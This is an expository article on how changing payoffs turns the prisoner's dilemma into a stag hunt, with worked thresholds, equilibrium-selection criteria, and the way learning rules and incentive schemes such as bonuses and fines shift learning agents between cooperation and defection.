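# Stag hunt versus prisoner's dilemma: how changing payoffs turns a dominance problem into a coordination problem for learning agents

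## The two games and the payoffs that separate them

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are two standard models in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In each game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and do worse than if both had cooperated. In the stag hunt, a player does best by matching the other's choice, so the choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

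A modest change in the payoffs turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each player then has a reason to cooperate, but only if the other is likely enough to cooperate too. Learning agents are players, human or machine, that adjust their choices in response to the payoffs they receive or the play they observe. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma push these agents towards defection, while in the stag hunt they may learn either to cooperate or to defect, depending on where they start.

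### The prisoners and the hunters

The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game with its payoffs a hundred times in a row. The story came from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford; Rasmusen (2005) dates his handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.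 Staying silent is called cooperation, because it helps the accomplice, and confessing is called defection.

The story behind the stag hunt game comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which imagines early humans hunting a deer. Each understands that he must keep his post, but if a hare passes within reach he goes after it "without scruple" and worries little about the prey his companions lose. Rousseau blames this on their failure to think about the future. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, points out that Rousseau leaves open what a hare is worth, what a share of the deer is worth, and whether other hunters might also run after the hare. Game theorists assume that a lone hunter never gets the stag, that anyone can catch a hare, and that a share of the stag is worth more than a hare. Under these assumptions, even a hunter who thinks carefully about the future may take the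 hare, for fear that the others will.

Game theorists label a player's four possible payoffs with letters from the prisoners' story. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. R, the reward, is the payoff for mutual cooperation, and P, the punishment, is the payoff for mutual defection. S, the sucker's payoff, is the payoff for cooperating alone. In the prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S. In the stag hunt it is R > T ≥ P > S, where cooperating means hunting stag and defecting means hunting hare. The table shows one player's payoffs in an example of each game. Both games are symmetric, so the other player's payoffs follow by exchanging the roles.

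| | Prisoner's dilemma: other cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma: other defects | Stag hunt: other cooperates | Stag hunt: other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 5 | S = 0 | R = 5 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 6 | P = 3 | T = 4 | P = 3 |

The prisoner's dilemma on the left, with T = 6, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 0, is the running example. The stag hunt on the right differs from it in one payoff.

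An action is dominant if it gives a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does. In the running example, defection is dominant because a defector gets 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 3 instead of 0 against another defector. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who switches from mutual defection drops from 3 to 0, while a player who switches from mutual cooperation rises from 5 to 6.

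With T at 4, defection is no longer dominant. A player who switches to defection against a cooperator now drops from 5 to 4, so mutual cooperation has become an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium because P and S have not changed, so a player who switches to cooperation alone still drops from 3 to 0. Mutual cooperation is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibrium does.

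Players also need different knowledge in the two games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the case for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma requires a player to know only their own payoffs, not what the other player wants or believes. For Skyrms, the stag hunt differs because a rational choice depends on beliefs about what the other player will do. Some theorists, including Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, object to using the prisoner's dilemma to represent the problem of cooperation at all. They argue that if cooperation is not an equilibrium, the problem has no solution for rational players. In the stag hunt, cooperation is an equilibrium, though players can fail to reach it.

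### Greed and fear

A player in the prisoner's dilemma has two reasons to defect, each corresponding to a difference between payoffs. Greed is T − R, what a player gains by defecting when the other cooperates. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting when the other defects. In the running example, greed is 1 and fear is 3. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* states that these terms are only labels for the differences and do not refer to emotions. The paper also adds a third difference, R − P, what each player gains when both cooperate rather than defect, which is 2 in the running example.

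*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) used greed and fear to define the social dilemmas that it then extended to learning agents. A two-player game with these four payoffs is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of greed and fear is positive. The third condition means that the players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns to exploit each other. In the running example, taking turns would average 3 a round, against 5 for cooperating. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sorts the standard dilemmas by the same two quantities. Both are positive in the prisoner's dilemma, only fear is positive in the stag hunt, and only greed is positive in chicken, which many biologists call snowdrift. If neither is positive, the game is harmony, in which cooperation is dominant and there is no dilemma.

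Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other, where swerving counts as cooperation. Each wants to be the one who drives on, but a crash is worse than swerving alone, so the best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, illustrates the other three games with stories about two men in a boat. In the first, each man has a pair of oars and a hot dinner waits on the far shore. Each will row even if the other sits idle, and rowing together gets them home sooner. This game is harmony, which Skyrms calls "Prisoner's Delight". In the second, the men sit side by side with one oar each. One man rowing alone turns the boat in circles, so neither wants to row unless the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt. In the third, each man has a pair of oars again, but there is no dinner and both are very tired. Both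 would still like to be across, but each prefers not to row whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In the payoffs for these stories, only P changes between the first game and the second, and only T between the second and the third.

Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, draws the same map using ranks alone, with each player ordering the four outcomes from worst to best. Swapping the top two payoffs turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and chicken into harmony (Bruns calls harmony "Concord"). Swapping the bottom two turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken and the stag hunt into harmony. Applying these swaps to the four numbers of the running example gives one game of each kind:

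| Game | Greed, T − R | Fear, P − S | Payoffs | Equilibria in which players do not randomise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 | T = 6, R = 5, P = 3, S = 0 | both defect |
| Stag hunt | −1 | 3 | R = 6, T = 5, P = 3, S = 0 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 1 | −3 | T = 6, R = 5, S = 3, P = 0 | one cooperates and the other defects |
| Harmony | −1 | −3 | R = 6, T = 5, S = 3, P = 0 | both cooperate |

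Swapping the top two payoffs in the ranking is therefore enough to leave the prisoner's dilemma, but only if the swap applies to both players. Suppose that T falls from 6 to 4 for one player and stays at 6 for the other. Defection is still dominant for the second player. The first would now prefer to cooperate with a cooperator, but can work out that the partner will defect, and so defects too. Mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of game a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, because its bad outcome depends on what the players know about each other. Both players therefore still defect if a fine binds only one of them, or if one is known to be greedy.

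### The cooperation threshold

The ranking of the payoffs determines which game the players are in, but the sizes of the payoffs determine how confident a player in a stag hunt must be that the other will cooperate before cooperation is worth the risk.

Suppose a player believes that the other will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating then pays pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting pays pT + (1 − p)P. Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected gain from cooperating:

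p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P)

The first term is greed with its sign reversed, weighted by the chance of meeting a cooperator. The second is fear with its sign reversed, weighted by the chance of meeting a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma, R − T and S − P are both negative, and any weighted average of two negative numbers is negative, so no belief about the other player makes cooperation the better choice. For the running example, the expression equals 2p − 3. Cooperating therefore yields 3 less than defecting when the other player is certain to defect, and the gap shrinks as p rises, but it is still 1 when the other player is certain to cooperate.

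In the stag hunt R − T is positive and S − P is still negative. The gain starts below zero at p = 0, rises in a straight line, and ends above zero at p = 1. It crosses zero once, where p(R − T) = (1 − p)(P − S). Solving for p gives the cooperation threshold:

p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the other player's probability of cooperating is above p*, and defecting does when it is below. At exactly p* a player is indifferent, so there is a third equilibrium in which both players cooperate at random with probability p*. This equilibrium is unstable because any small shift in expectations gives both players a reason to move towards cooperating or defecting.

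With R = 5, P = 3 and S = 0 fixed as in the running example, the formula becomes p* = 3/(8 − T) for any T below 5.

| T | Gain from cooperating | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2p − 3 | none; defection is dominant |
| 5 | 3p − 3 | 1; cooperating never pays strictly more |
| 4 | 4p − 3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 5p − 3 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 6p − 3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 7p − 3 | 3/7 |

Lowering the temptation T from 6 to 4 turns the game into a stag hunt, but a player must still be at least 75% sure that the other will cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice. Lowering T to 2 reduces this threshold, p*, to 50%. No reduction in T can bring it to zero, because the numerator of p* is fear, which stays at 3 whatever the value of T. Both players are therefore still right to defect if they distrust each other enough.

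The threshold depends only on greed and fear, not on R − P, the players' gain from reaching the better equilibrium. Raising R and T by the same amount therefore makes mutual cooperation more valuable without making it less risky to attempt. For example, the stag hunt made by swapping the top two payoffs (R = 6, T = 5) has the same threshold, 3/4, as the one made by lowering T to 4, although mutual cooperation is worth more in the first.

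In the row with T = 2, T is below P, which breaks the ordering R > T ≥ P > S, and writers disagree on whether such a game is a stag hunt. In the narrow usage, which van Damme and Carlsson (1993) follow in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, so T = P. Skyrms starts from the same version, with payoffs of 4 for the stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone, which again gives a threshold of 3/4. He then lets the hare's value vary a little, since a hunter may do better with no competitor after the same hares, and adopts the "more inclusive usage". *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), which deals with learning agents, likewise allows T to equal or exceed P, while *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* requires T to be strictly larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy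 is the most permissive. It allows T and P in either order as long as both lie between R and S, so T = 2 still gives a stag hunt. Bruns's classification lists the T = 2 game separately as Assurance, a name that other writers use for the stag hunt itself.

The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since all these games have the same two equilibria and the same formula for p*, but it has some substance when the players can talk beforehand. With T = 4 and P = 3, a player who intends to defect still prefers a partner who cooperates, and so has a reason to promise cooperation falsely. The promise carries no information, because honest and dishonest players would both make it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made a similar argument in 1990. If T equals P, a defector gains nothing from lying. If T is 2, lying lowers the defector's payoff, so a promise to cooperate is easier to believe.

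### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

A stag hunt has two equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* gives two criteria for choosing between them. Payoff dominance always favours mutual cooperation in a stag hunt. Risk dominance compares what each player would lose by deviating alone, which is R − T at mutual cooperation and P − S at mutual defection. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger. With T = 4, the products are 1 × 1 = 1 for mutual cooperation and 3 × 3 = 9 for mutual defection, so mutual defection is risk dominant.

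In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns more against such a partner when T + P > R + S, which is the same condition as p* > 1/2. At T = 4, defecting averages 3.5 and cooperating averages 2.5. At T = 2, both average 2.5 and neither equilibrium is risk dominant. At T = 1, cooperating has the higher average.

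Hare is risk dominant in many textbook stag hunts, but the definition doesn't require it. With T = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, raising R from 5 to 9 lowers p* to 3/8, which makes mutual cooperation risk dominant as well as payoff dominant. Skyrms's payoffs for the men with one oar each (R = 3, T = P = 2, S = 1) put the threshold at exactly one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term "stag hunt dilemma" for games in which hare is risk dominant. It also discusses maximin, a more cautious rule under which a player picks the action whose worst result is least bad. Because S is the lowest payoff, a player following maximin hunts hare in every stag hunt. But the rule suits games against an opponent who wants to harm the player, and a fellow hunter doesn't want that.

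Where the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. The usual defence is that players know they would agree on the better equilibrium if they could talk, so they can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson find this close to assuming collective rationality rather than deriving it from individual rationality. They test it with a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both gain if both accept, yet they suspect that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk. Hesitating is reasonable because you lose nothing by declining, whereas accepting has a positive expected payoff only if the other person is more than 90% likely to accept.

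Carlsson and van Damme's argument for risk dominance starts from a small amount of doubt about the payoffs. Take a stag hunt in which hunting hare pays x, hunting stag together pays 1 and hunting stag alone pays 0, so that the threshold p* equals x. Suppose each player observes x with a slight error, and x might be above 1, where hare is dominant, or below 0, where stag is. Somewhere in between, players must switch from stag to hare. A player who observes exactly the switching value can't tell whether the other saw a slightly higher or lower number, so the other is equally likely to hunt hare or stag. Hunting stag is then worth 1/2 on average, and because the player is indifferent at the switching value, hare must be worth 1/2 too. Players therefore hunt hare whenever x is above 1/2, as risk dominance prescribes, and they reach this choice by individual reasoning alone. The argument is most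 persuasive when players are unsure of the payoffs. It does not carry over neatly to larger groups, where Carlsson and van Damme show that rival theories of equilibrium selection generally give different answers. Harsanyi changed his position in 1995 and adopted risk dominance as the criterion.

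## The same learning rules run on both games

Many learners never see the payoff table. They try an action, receive a payoff and adjust. One way to compare the two games for such a learner is to hold the other player's choice fixed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that this turns the game into a two-armed bandit, the standard problem of repeatedly choosing between two options whose payoffs are unknown at first. A learner solves it by trying both options and settling on the one with the higher payoff.

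In the running example, defecting is better in both bandits, whether the partner is frozen at cooperation or at defection. With T = 4, cooperating is better against a frozen cooperator, but defecting is still better against a frozen defector.

Garrido-Merchán warns that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct only while they don't change, and a partner that is also learning does change. This hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always remains better, even though the size of its advantage changes as the partner learns. In the stag hunt with T = 4, the better action switches when the partner's probability of cooperating, p, crosses 3/4, so an action that does well early in training can later become the worse one.

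### Three rules from two starting points

Suppose one pair of players starts out cooperating 60% of the time and another pair 80%, on either side of the 75% threshold in the T = 4 game. Each pair ends up in the same place whichever of three common learning rules the players use.

Under belief learning, each player estimates how likely the other is to cooperate and picks the action with the higher expected payoff. In the simplest version, called fictitious play, the estimate is the share of past rounds in which the other cooperated. Suppose each player starts as if the other had cooperated in six of ten past rounds. In the T = 4 game, the expected gain from cooperating is 4 × 0.6 − 3 = −0.6, so both players defect. The estimate falls to 6/11, or about 0.55, and both defect again. After ten rounds, it is 0.3. If they instead start with eight of ten, the gain is 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2, so both cooperate,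 and the estimate rises to 0.9 after ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain is −1.8 at 0.6 and −1.4 at 0.8, so both players defect with either initial estimate.

If the two players in the T = 4 game start with estimates of 0.8 and 0.6, the first player cooperates in the first round and the second defects. The first player's estimate then drops to 8/11, about 0.73, which is below the threshold. The second player's rises only to 7/11, about 0.64, so both defect from then on.

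Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology and describe a large population in which a share x cooperates and players meet at random. Each type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Cooperators beat the average by (1 − x) times the gain from cooperating, which gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (gain from cooperating when p = x)

The equation also describes individual agents learning independently by trial and error, a result that *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) credits to Börgers and Sarin, among others. In this case, x is the probability that an agent cooperates.

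Because x(1 − x) is positive whenever both actions are in use, cooperation rises when the gain is positive and falls when it is negative. In the prisoner's dilemma, dx/dt is 0.24 × (−1.8) = −0.432 at a cooperation rate of 0.6 and 0.16 × (−1.4) = −0.224 at 0.8. With T = 4, it is −0.144 at 0.6 but +0.032 at 0.8. Cooperation grows slowly from 0.8 at first because the population is only just above the threshold.

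Policy gradient is a family of methods for training AI agents, including some of the best-known game-playing systems. Each player i cooperates with probability θᵢ and repeatedly changes θᵢ by a small step in the direction that raises that player's own expected payoff. This payoff is linear in θᵢ, so its slope is exactly the gain from cooperating at the partner's current rate. The update is therefore

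θᵢ ← θᵢ + α × (gain from cooperating when p is the partner's rate)

where α is the step size. With T = 4, α = 0.1 and both players at 0.6, their rates run 0.54, 0.46, 0.34, 0.17 and then 0. From 0.8 they run 0.82, 0.85, 0.89, 0.94 and then 1. The distance from the threshold grows by 40% at each step, whichever side the players are on.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma, from 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma, from 0.8 | T = 4, from 0.6 | T = 4, from 0.8 |
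|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief learning: estimate after ten rounds | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Replicator dynamics: initial dx/dt | −0.432 | −0.224 | −0.144 | +0.032 |
| Policy gradient, α = 0.1: final rate | 0 after 3 steps | 0 after 5 steps | 0 after 5 steps | 1 after 5 steps |

The three rules agree because they respond to the sign of the same expected gain. Most policy gradient programs adjust an underlying number and convert it to a probability, often with the softmax function. This conversion slows learning when the probability is near 0 or 1 but doesn't reverse its direction. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) cites a formal link between softmax policy gradient and replicator dynamics.

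When the players start at different rates, the single threshold becomes a line across the square of possible starting points. Under the simple update with T = 4, player 1's rate changes in proportion to 4θ₂ − 3 and player 2's in proportion to 4θ₁ − 3. The sum of the rates therefore changes in proportion to 4(θ₁ + θ₂) − 6, which is zero when the rates add up to 1.5. Players who start above that line learn to cooperate, and those who start below it learn to defect. The basin of attraction of mutual cooperation is a triangle in one corner that covers one-eighth of the square.

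### When hunting alone is costly

Researchers have known since at least 2021 that policy gradient tends to miss the better equilibrium. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a limit on how often it succeeds. They considered stag hunts in which R − T = ε(P − S), with ε between 0 and 1, and drew each player's starting rate at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of ending at mutual stag is then at most

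(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²)

Since the cooperation threshold is p* = 1/(1 + ε), this bound equals 1 − p*². Both players start below the threshold with probability p*², and from there their cooperation rates can only fall, so the bound is the probability that at least one player starts at or above the threshold. For the T = 4 game it is 7/16, or 44%, well above the true probability of one-eighth, because many pairs with only one player above the threshold also end up defecting.

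Tang and colleagues also trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. They set R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1 and made it progressively worse to hunt stag alone, with ten runs for each value of S. Their formula gives these bounds:

| Payoff S for hunting stag alone | Threshold p* | Upper bound on reaching mutual stag |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.86 | 27% |
| −20 | 0.95 | 9% |
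| −50 | 0.98 | 4% |
| −100 | 0.99 | 2% |

The theorem covers the simple update, not PPO, so the bounds are only a guide to what PPO will do. But the runs followed the same pattern. Agents rarely reached mutual stag, and did so less often as S fell.

Tang and colleagues proposed a remedy called reward randomisation, which trains a pair of agents on each of N random sets of payoffs and keeps the pair that does best in the original game. If the random payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the probability that at least one pair learns to hunt stag is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. For N = 10 this is over 99%, however low the payoff for hunting stag alone is in the original game. Further training on the original payoffs doesn't undo the result, because mutual stag hunting is an equilibrium of that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same further training would undo cooperation, because each agent would gain by defecting.

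### Hunting on a grid

Hunting stag is a single choice in a matrix game, but in a richer environment agents must first learn how to hunt, and this can keep them from the better equilibrium even when the payoffs favour it. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* tested two agents on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Agents who reached the stag together earned 25 each, an agent who reached it alone lost 1, and a plant was worth 2. The experiment had eight versions, which varied whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag did, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or at random. Both agents trained with PPO, each learning separately from its own rewards, in five runs per version.

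In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time, though never exclusively. In the other three, they settled almost entirely on plants, earning about 4 between them when 50 was possible. The stag moved randomly in all three of these versions, and in one of the five more successful ones. Training for up to twelve times as long, with a search over the algorithm's settings, did not help.

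The payoffs alone don't explain this. In the matrix game they define, an agent should hunt whenever the probability that its partner hunts is above 3/26, or about 0.12. Mutual hunting is therefore risk dominant by the earlier definition, as well as payoff dominant, although the experimenters call foraging risk dominant. It is clearer to say that the agents learned the safe equilibrium, in which neither risks the loss from hunting alone.

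A likely explanation is that untrained agents almost never reach a randomly moving stag at the same moment. A learner's expected reward from hunting depends on the chance that its partner will be there too, which can be below 0.12 even if the partner has no aversion to hunting. The experimenters also trained a single controller to move both agents and maximise their combined reward, which removed any uncertainty about what the other agent would choose. The controller did about as badly in the same three versions, which supports this explanation. The result is therefore stronger evidence that joint actions are hard to discover than that learners distrust each other.

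The agents could still learn to hunt if they first trained with different rewards. The experimenters removed the reward for plants and added a small penalty for each time step, trained the agents for 500 iterations, and then restored the original rewards for another 500. The agents kept hunting together often enough to earn far more than they could by foraging. As with reward randomisation, a temporary change in the payoffs was enough because hunting together, once learned, could sustain itself under the original payoffs.

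### Learning rules that change the boundary

So far, the learners have treated their partners' behaviour as fixed, even though the partners were also learning. A player who accounts for the partner's learning has an extra reason to cooperate. In the T = 4 game, when a player cooperates more often, the partner gains more from cooperating, so the partner's next update is more favourable to cooperation. This benefits the player, who always earns more when the partner cooperates.

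Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, ran two learning rules on the same stag hunt from 441 evenly spaced starting points. Ordinary policy gradient reached mutual stag from 27.0% of them. A version that also took account of the partner's future updates reached it from 42.6%. This version succeeded from every starting point where ordinary policy gradient had, and the additional successes lay mainly along the edge of that region. Giving the partner's future updates more weight raised the share to as much as 62.8%, whereas taking larger steps with ordinary policy gradient left it at about 27%. The benefit was much less clear in tests with neural networks in more complex environments, where one lucky run accounted for most of the apparent gain.

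Other rules can lead to cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied learners with an aspiration level, a payoff they regard as good enough. After each round, a player becomes more likely to repeat an action that paid more than this level and less likely to repeat one that paid less. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated the model. The size of each adjustment depends on a stimulus s, which is the payoff minus the aspiration level, divided by the largest such difference in the game. With learning rate l, the probability q of the action just taken becomes

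q + (1 − q)ls if s is positive, or q + qls if s is negative

Suppose both players in the running example have an aspiration level of 4, a learning rate of 0.5 and a 0.6 probability of cooperating. If both cooperate, each earns 5, which is above the aspiration level, so each player's probability of cooperating rises to 0.65. If both defect, each earns 3, which is below the aspiration level, so each becomes less likely to defect and the probability of cooperating also rises to 0.65. If only one cooperates, that player's probability of cooperating falls to 0.3 and the defector's falls to 0.45. Dominance has little effect here because the learner never compares the 5 it earns from mutual cooperation with the 6 it would have earned by defecting.

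In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and an aspiration level of 2, Izquierdo and colleagues found that the average adjustment pulls both players towards cooperating 37% of the time. But a long enough run of mutual cooperation makes defection so unlikely that the run may never end. In this game the process eventually settles into permanent cooperation with probability 1, though how long this takes depends on the learning rate. Almost all simulated pairs were cooperating after 512 rounds with a learning rate of 0.5, while most pairs with a rate of 1/16 were still cooperating about 37% of the time after more than two million. Occasional mistakes can also break up the runs that sustain cooperation.

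If the aspiration level is 0.5, mutual defection satisfies both players too. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection then both reinforce themselves, although only mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. When both players start with a 90% chance of cooperating and learn at a rate of 0.5, about 70% of pairs settle on cooperation and 30% on defection. For these learners, a prisoner's dilemma has two stable outcomes, much as a stag hunt does for learners who compare expected payoffs. Flache and Macy (2002) found that players can also reach lasting cooperation by chance under Roth and Erev's model of reinforcement, so the effect doesn't depend on one formula.

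### Replacing payoffs with evidence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues keep the replicator equation but change how it scores each action. Their model describes a player planning against an imagined opponent, who cooperates with probability y. The ordinary score for cooperating is the expected payoff, yR + (1 − y)S. The Bayesian version replaces the probabilities with their logarithms, giving R ln y + S ln(1 − y). The gain from cooperating becomes

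(R − T) ln y + (S − P) ln(1 − y)

The new score treats an action's payoffs as a prediction of how often the opponent will make each choice. In the T = 4 game, cooperating yields 5 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, so it counts as a prediction of five cooperations and no defections. Defecting counts as a prediction of four cooperations and three defections. The score is the logarithm of the probability of the predicted sequence of choices, given y, and the player shifts towards the action whose prediction is more likely.

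This moves the boundary in a stag hunt. With T = 4, the two predictions are equally likely when y = (1 − y)³, which puts the boundary at about 0.32 instead of the usual 0.75. Players who start at 0.6 therefore end up cooperating, whereas they defected under the three ordinary rules. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyze the game with T = 3, where the boundary falls from 0.60 to about 0.43. Mutual defection is still risk dominant in that game, since risk dominance depends only on the payoffs, but more than half of all starting points now lead to mutual cooperation.

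In the prisoner's dilemma, the change reverses the outcome, and cooperation takes over from any start in which both players use both actions. In the running example, defecting stands for six cooperations and three defections, while cooperating stands for five cooperations and no defections. The prediction for defecting therefore includes every event in the prediction for cooperating, plus four more. Each extra event multiplies the probability by a number below one, so defecting always has the lower score. The same disadvantage applies to any action with higher payoffs against every choice, so players in the harmony game, where cooperation is dominant, end up defecting.

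Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this inversion of dominance holds in two-player games with any number of actions. If an action has a strictly higher payoff than every alternative whatever the opponent chooses, it disappears, provided the opponent has at least two actions and every action starts with positive probability. If the dominant action ties with an alternative against some of the opponent's choices, it becomes less likely but may not disappear.

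The result also depends on scoring the predicted choices as one particular sequence. If the model scored the number of choices of each kind, in any order, the inversion could fail. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the inversion still holds with this scoring, but it fails near some cooperation rates if every payoff is 20 higher. Adding 20 to every payoff doesn't change the players' incentives, so it's unclear why it should matter to a learner. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't present the Bayesian rule as more rational than the ordinary one, and they leave open whether any reinforcement learning algorithm behaves like it on average.

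The payoffs set the incentives, so none of these changes to the learning rule alters them. But the boundary between learning to cooperate and learning to defect depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs, and it equals p* only for some rules.

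## A bonus for cooperating or a fine for defecting

The boundary between learning to cooperate and learning to defect also moves when someone changes the payoffs. Suppose an outside party, such as an employer or the designer of a training environment, adds a bonus b to a player's payoff whenever that player cooperates, whatever the other player does. The bonus raises R and S by b and leaves T and P as they were. Greed therefore falls from T − R to T − R − b, and fear falls from P − S to P − S − b. The game is a stag hunt when greed is negative and fear is still positive, which requires

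T − R < b < P − S

In the running example, greed is 1 and fear is 3, so any bonus b between 1 and 3 produces a stag hunt. The bonus raises the expected gain from cooperating from 2p − 3 to 2p − 3 + b, which is zero at the threshold p* = (3 − b)/2.

| Bonus b | Greed | Fear | Game | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | none; defection is dominant |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Stag hunt | 0.75 |
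| 2 | −1 | 1 | Stag hunt | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Stag hunt | 0.25 |
| 3.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | Harmony | none; cooperation is dominant |

Two policy gradient learners that start by cooperating 60% of the time would learn to defect if the bonus is 1.5 and to cooperate if it is 2.

In the running example, the game passes through the stag hunt only because fear is larger than greed. If greed is larger, a growing bonus removes fear first and the game becomes chicken. For instance, with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2, greed is 2 and fear is 1. With a bonus of 1.5, a population following replicator dynamics then settles at half cooperators and half defectors.

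In the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit. Defecting saves c whatever the other player does, so greed and fear both equal c. Any bonus above c therefore makes cooperation dominant and changes the game directly from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game.

A fine of b on every defection lowers T and P by b, so it reduces greed and fear by the same amounts as the bonus. With b = 2, the bonus gives T = 6, R = 7, P = 3 and S = 2, while the fine gives T = 4, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Every payoff is 2 lower under the fine, so the differences between payoffs and the threshold of 1/2 are the same. Learners that respond only to the difference between the two actions' payoffs behave identically in both games, but learners with an aspiration level may not. If that level is 4, a player who earns 6 by exploiting a cooperator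 under the bonus becomes more likely to defect again, but one who earns 4 by doing so under the fine does not.

The two schemes also differ in what they cost the outside party. When both players cooperate, a bonus of 2 each costs 4 every round, while the fine costs nothing because nobody incurs it. The outside party can therefore spend less by offering bonuses while cooperation is rare and switching to fines once it is common. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015), in *First carrot, then stick*, studied an institution that rewards cooperators until their share of the population passes a threshold, and then punishes defectors instead. They found that it could establish full cooperation and restore it after a setback.

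### Changing only one payoff

An incentive can also apply to just one of the four outcomes. A fine only for exploiting a cooperator lowers only T, so greed shrinks while fear stays at 3. In the running example, a fine of 2 for exploiting a cooperator gives the T = 4 stag hunt, with its threshold of 3/4, whereas a fine of 2 on every defection gives a threshold of 1/2. The narrower fine would have to be 4 to reach the same threshold, and no fine of this kind can make cooperation dominant, because it leaves fear unchanged.

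Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested a fine of this kind on 276 students at Brown University. The students played in groups of four, with a new random partner from the group each round. The first ten rounds were a prisoner's dilemma with T = 60, R = 50, P = 40 and S = 10, and by the tenth only 7% of choices were cooperative. Each group then voted on whether to introduce a fine of 12 for defecting against a cooperator, which would lower T to 48. In some groups, a random draw by the computer determined the outcome instead of the vote.

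The fine turned the game into a stag hunt, but cooperating had the higher expected payoff only if the other player's chance of cooperating was above 30/32, or about 94%. A fine of 20 on every defection would have lowered this threshold to 50%. In the first round with the fine, 50% of players cooperated if the computer had imposed it and 72% if their group had voted for it. Over all ten rounds, the averages were 33% and 65%, respectively.

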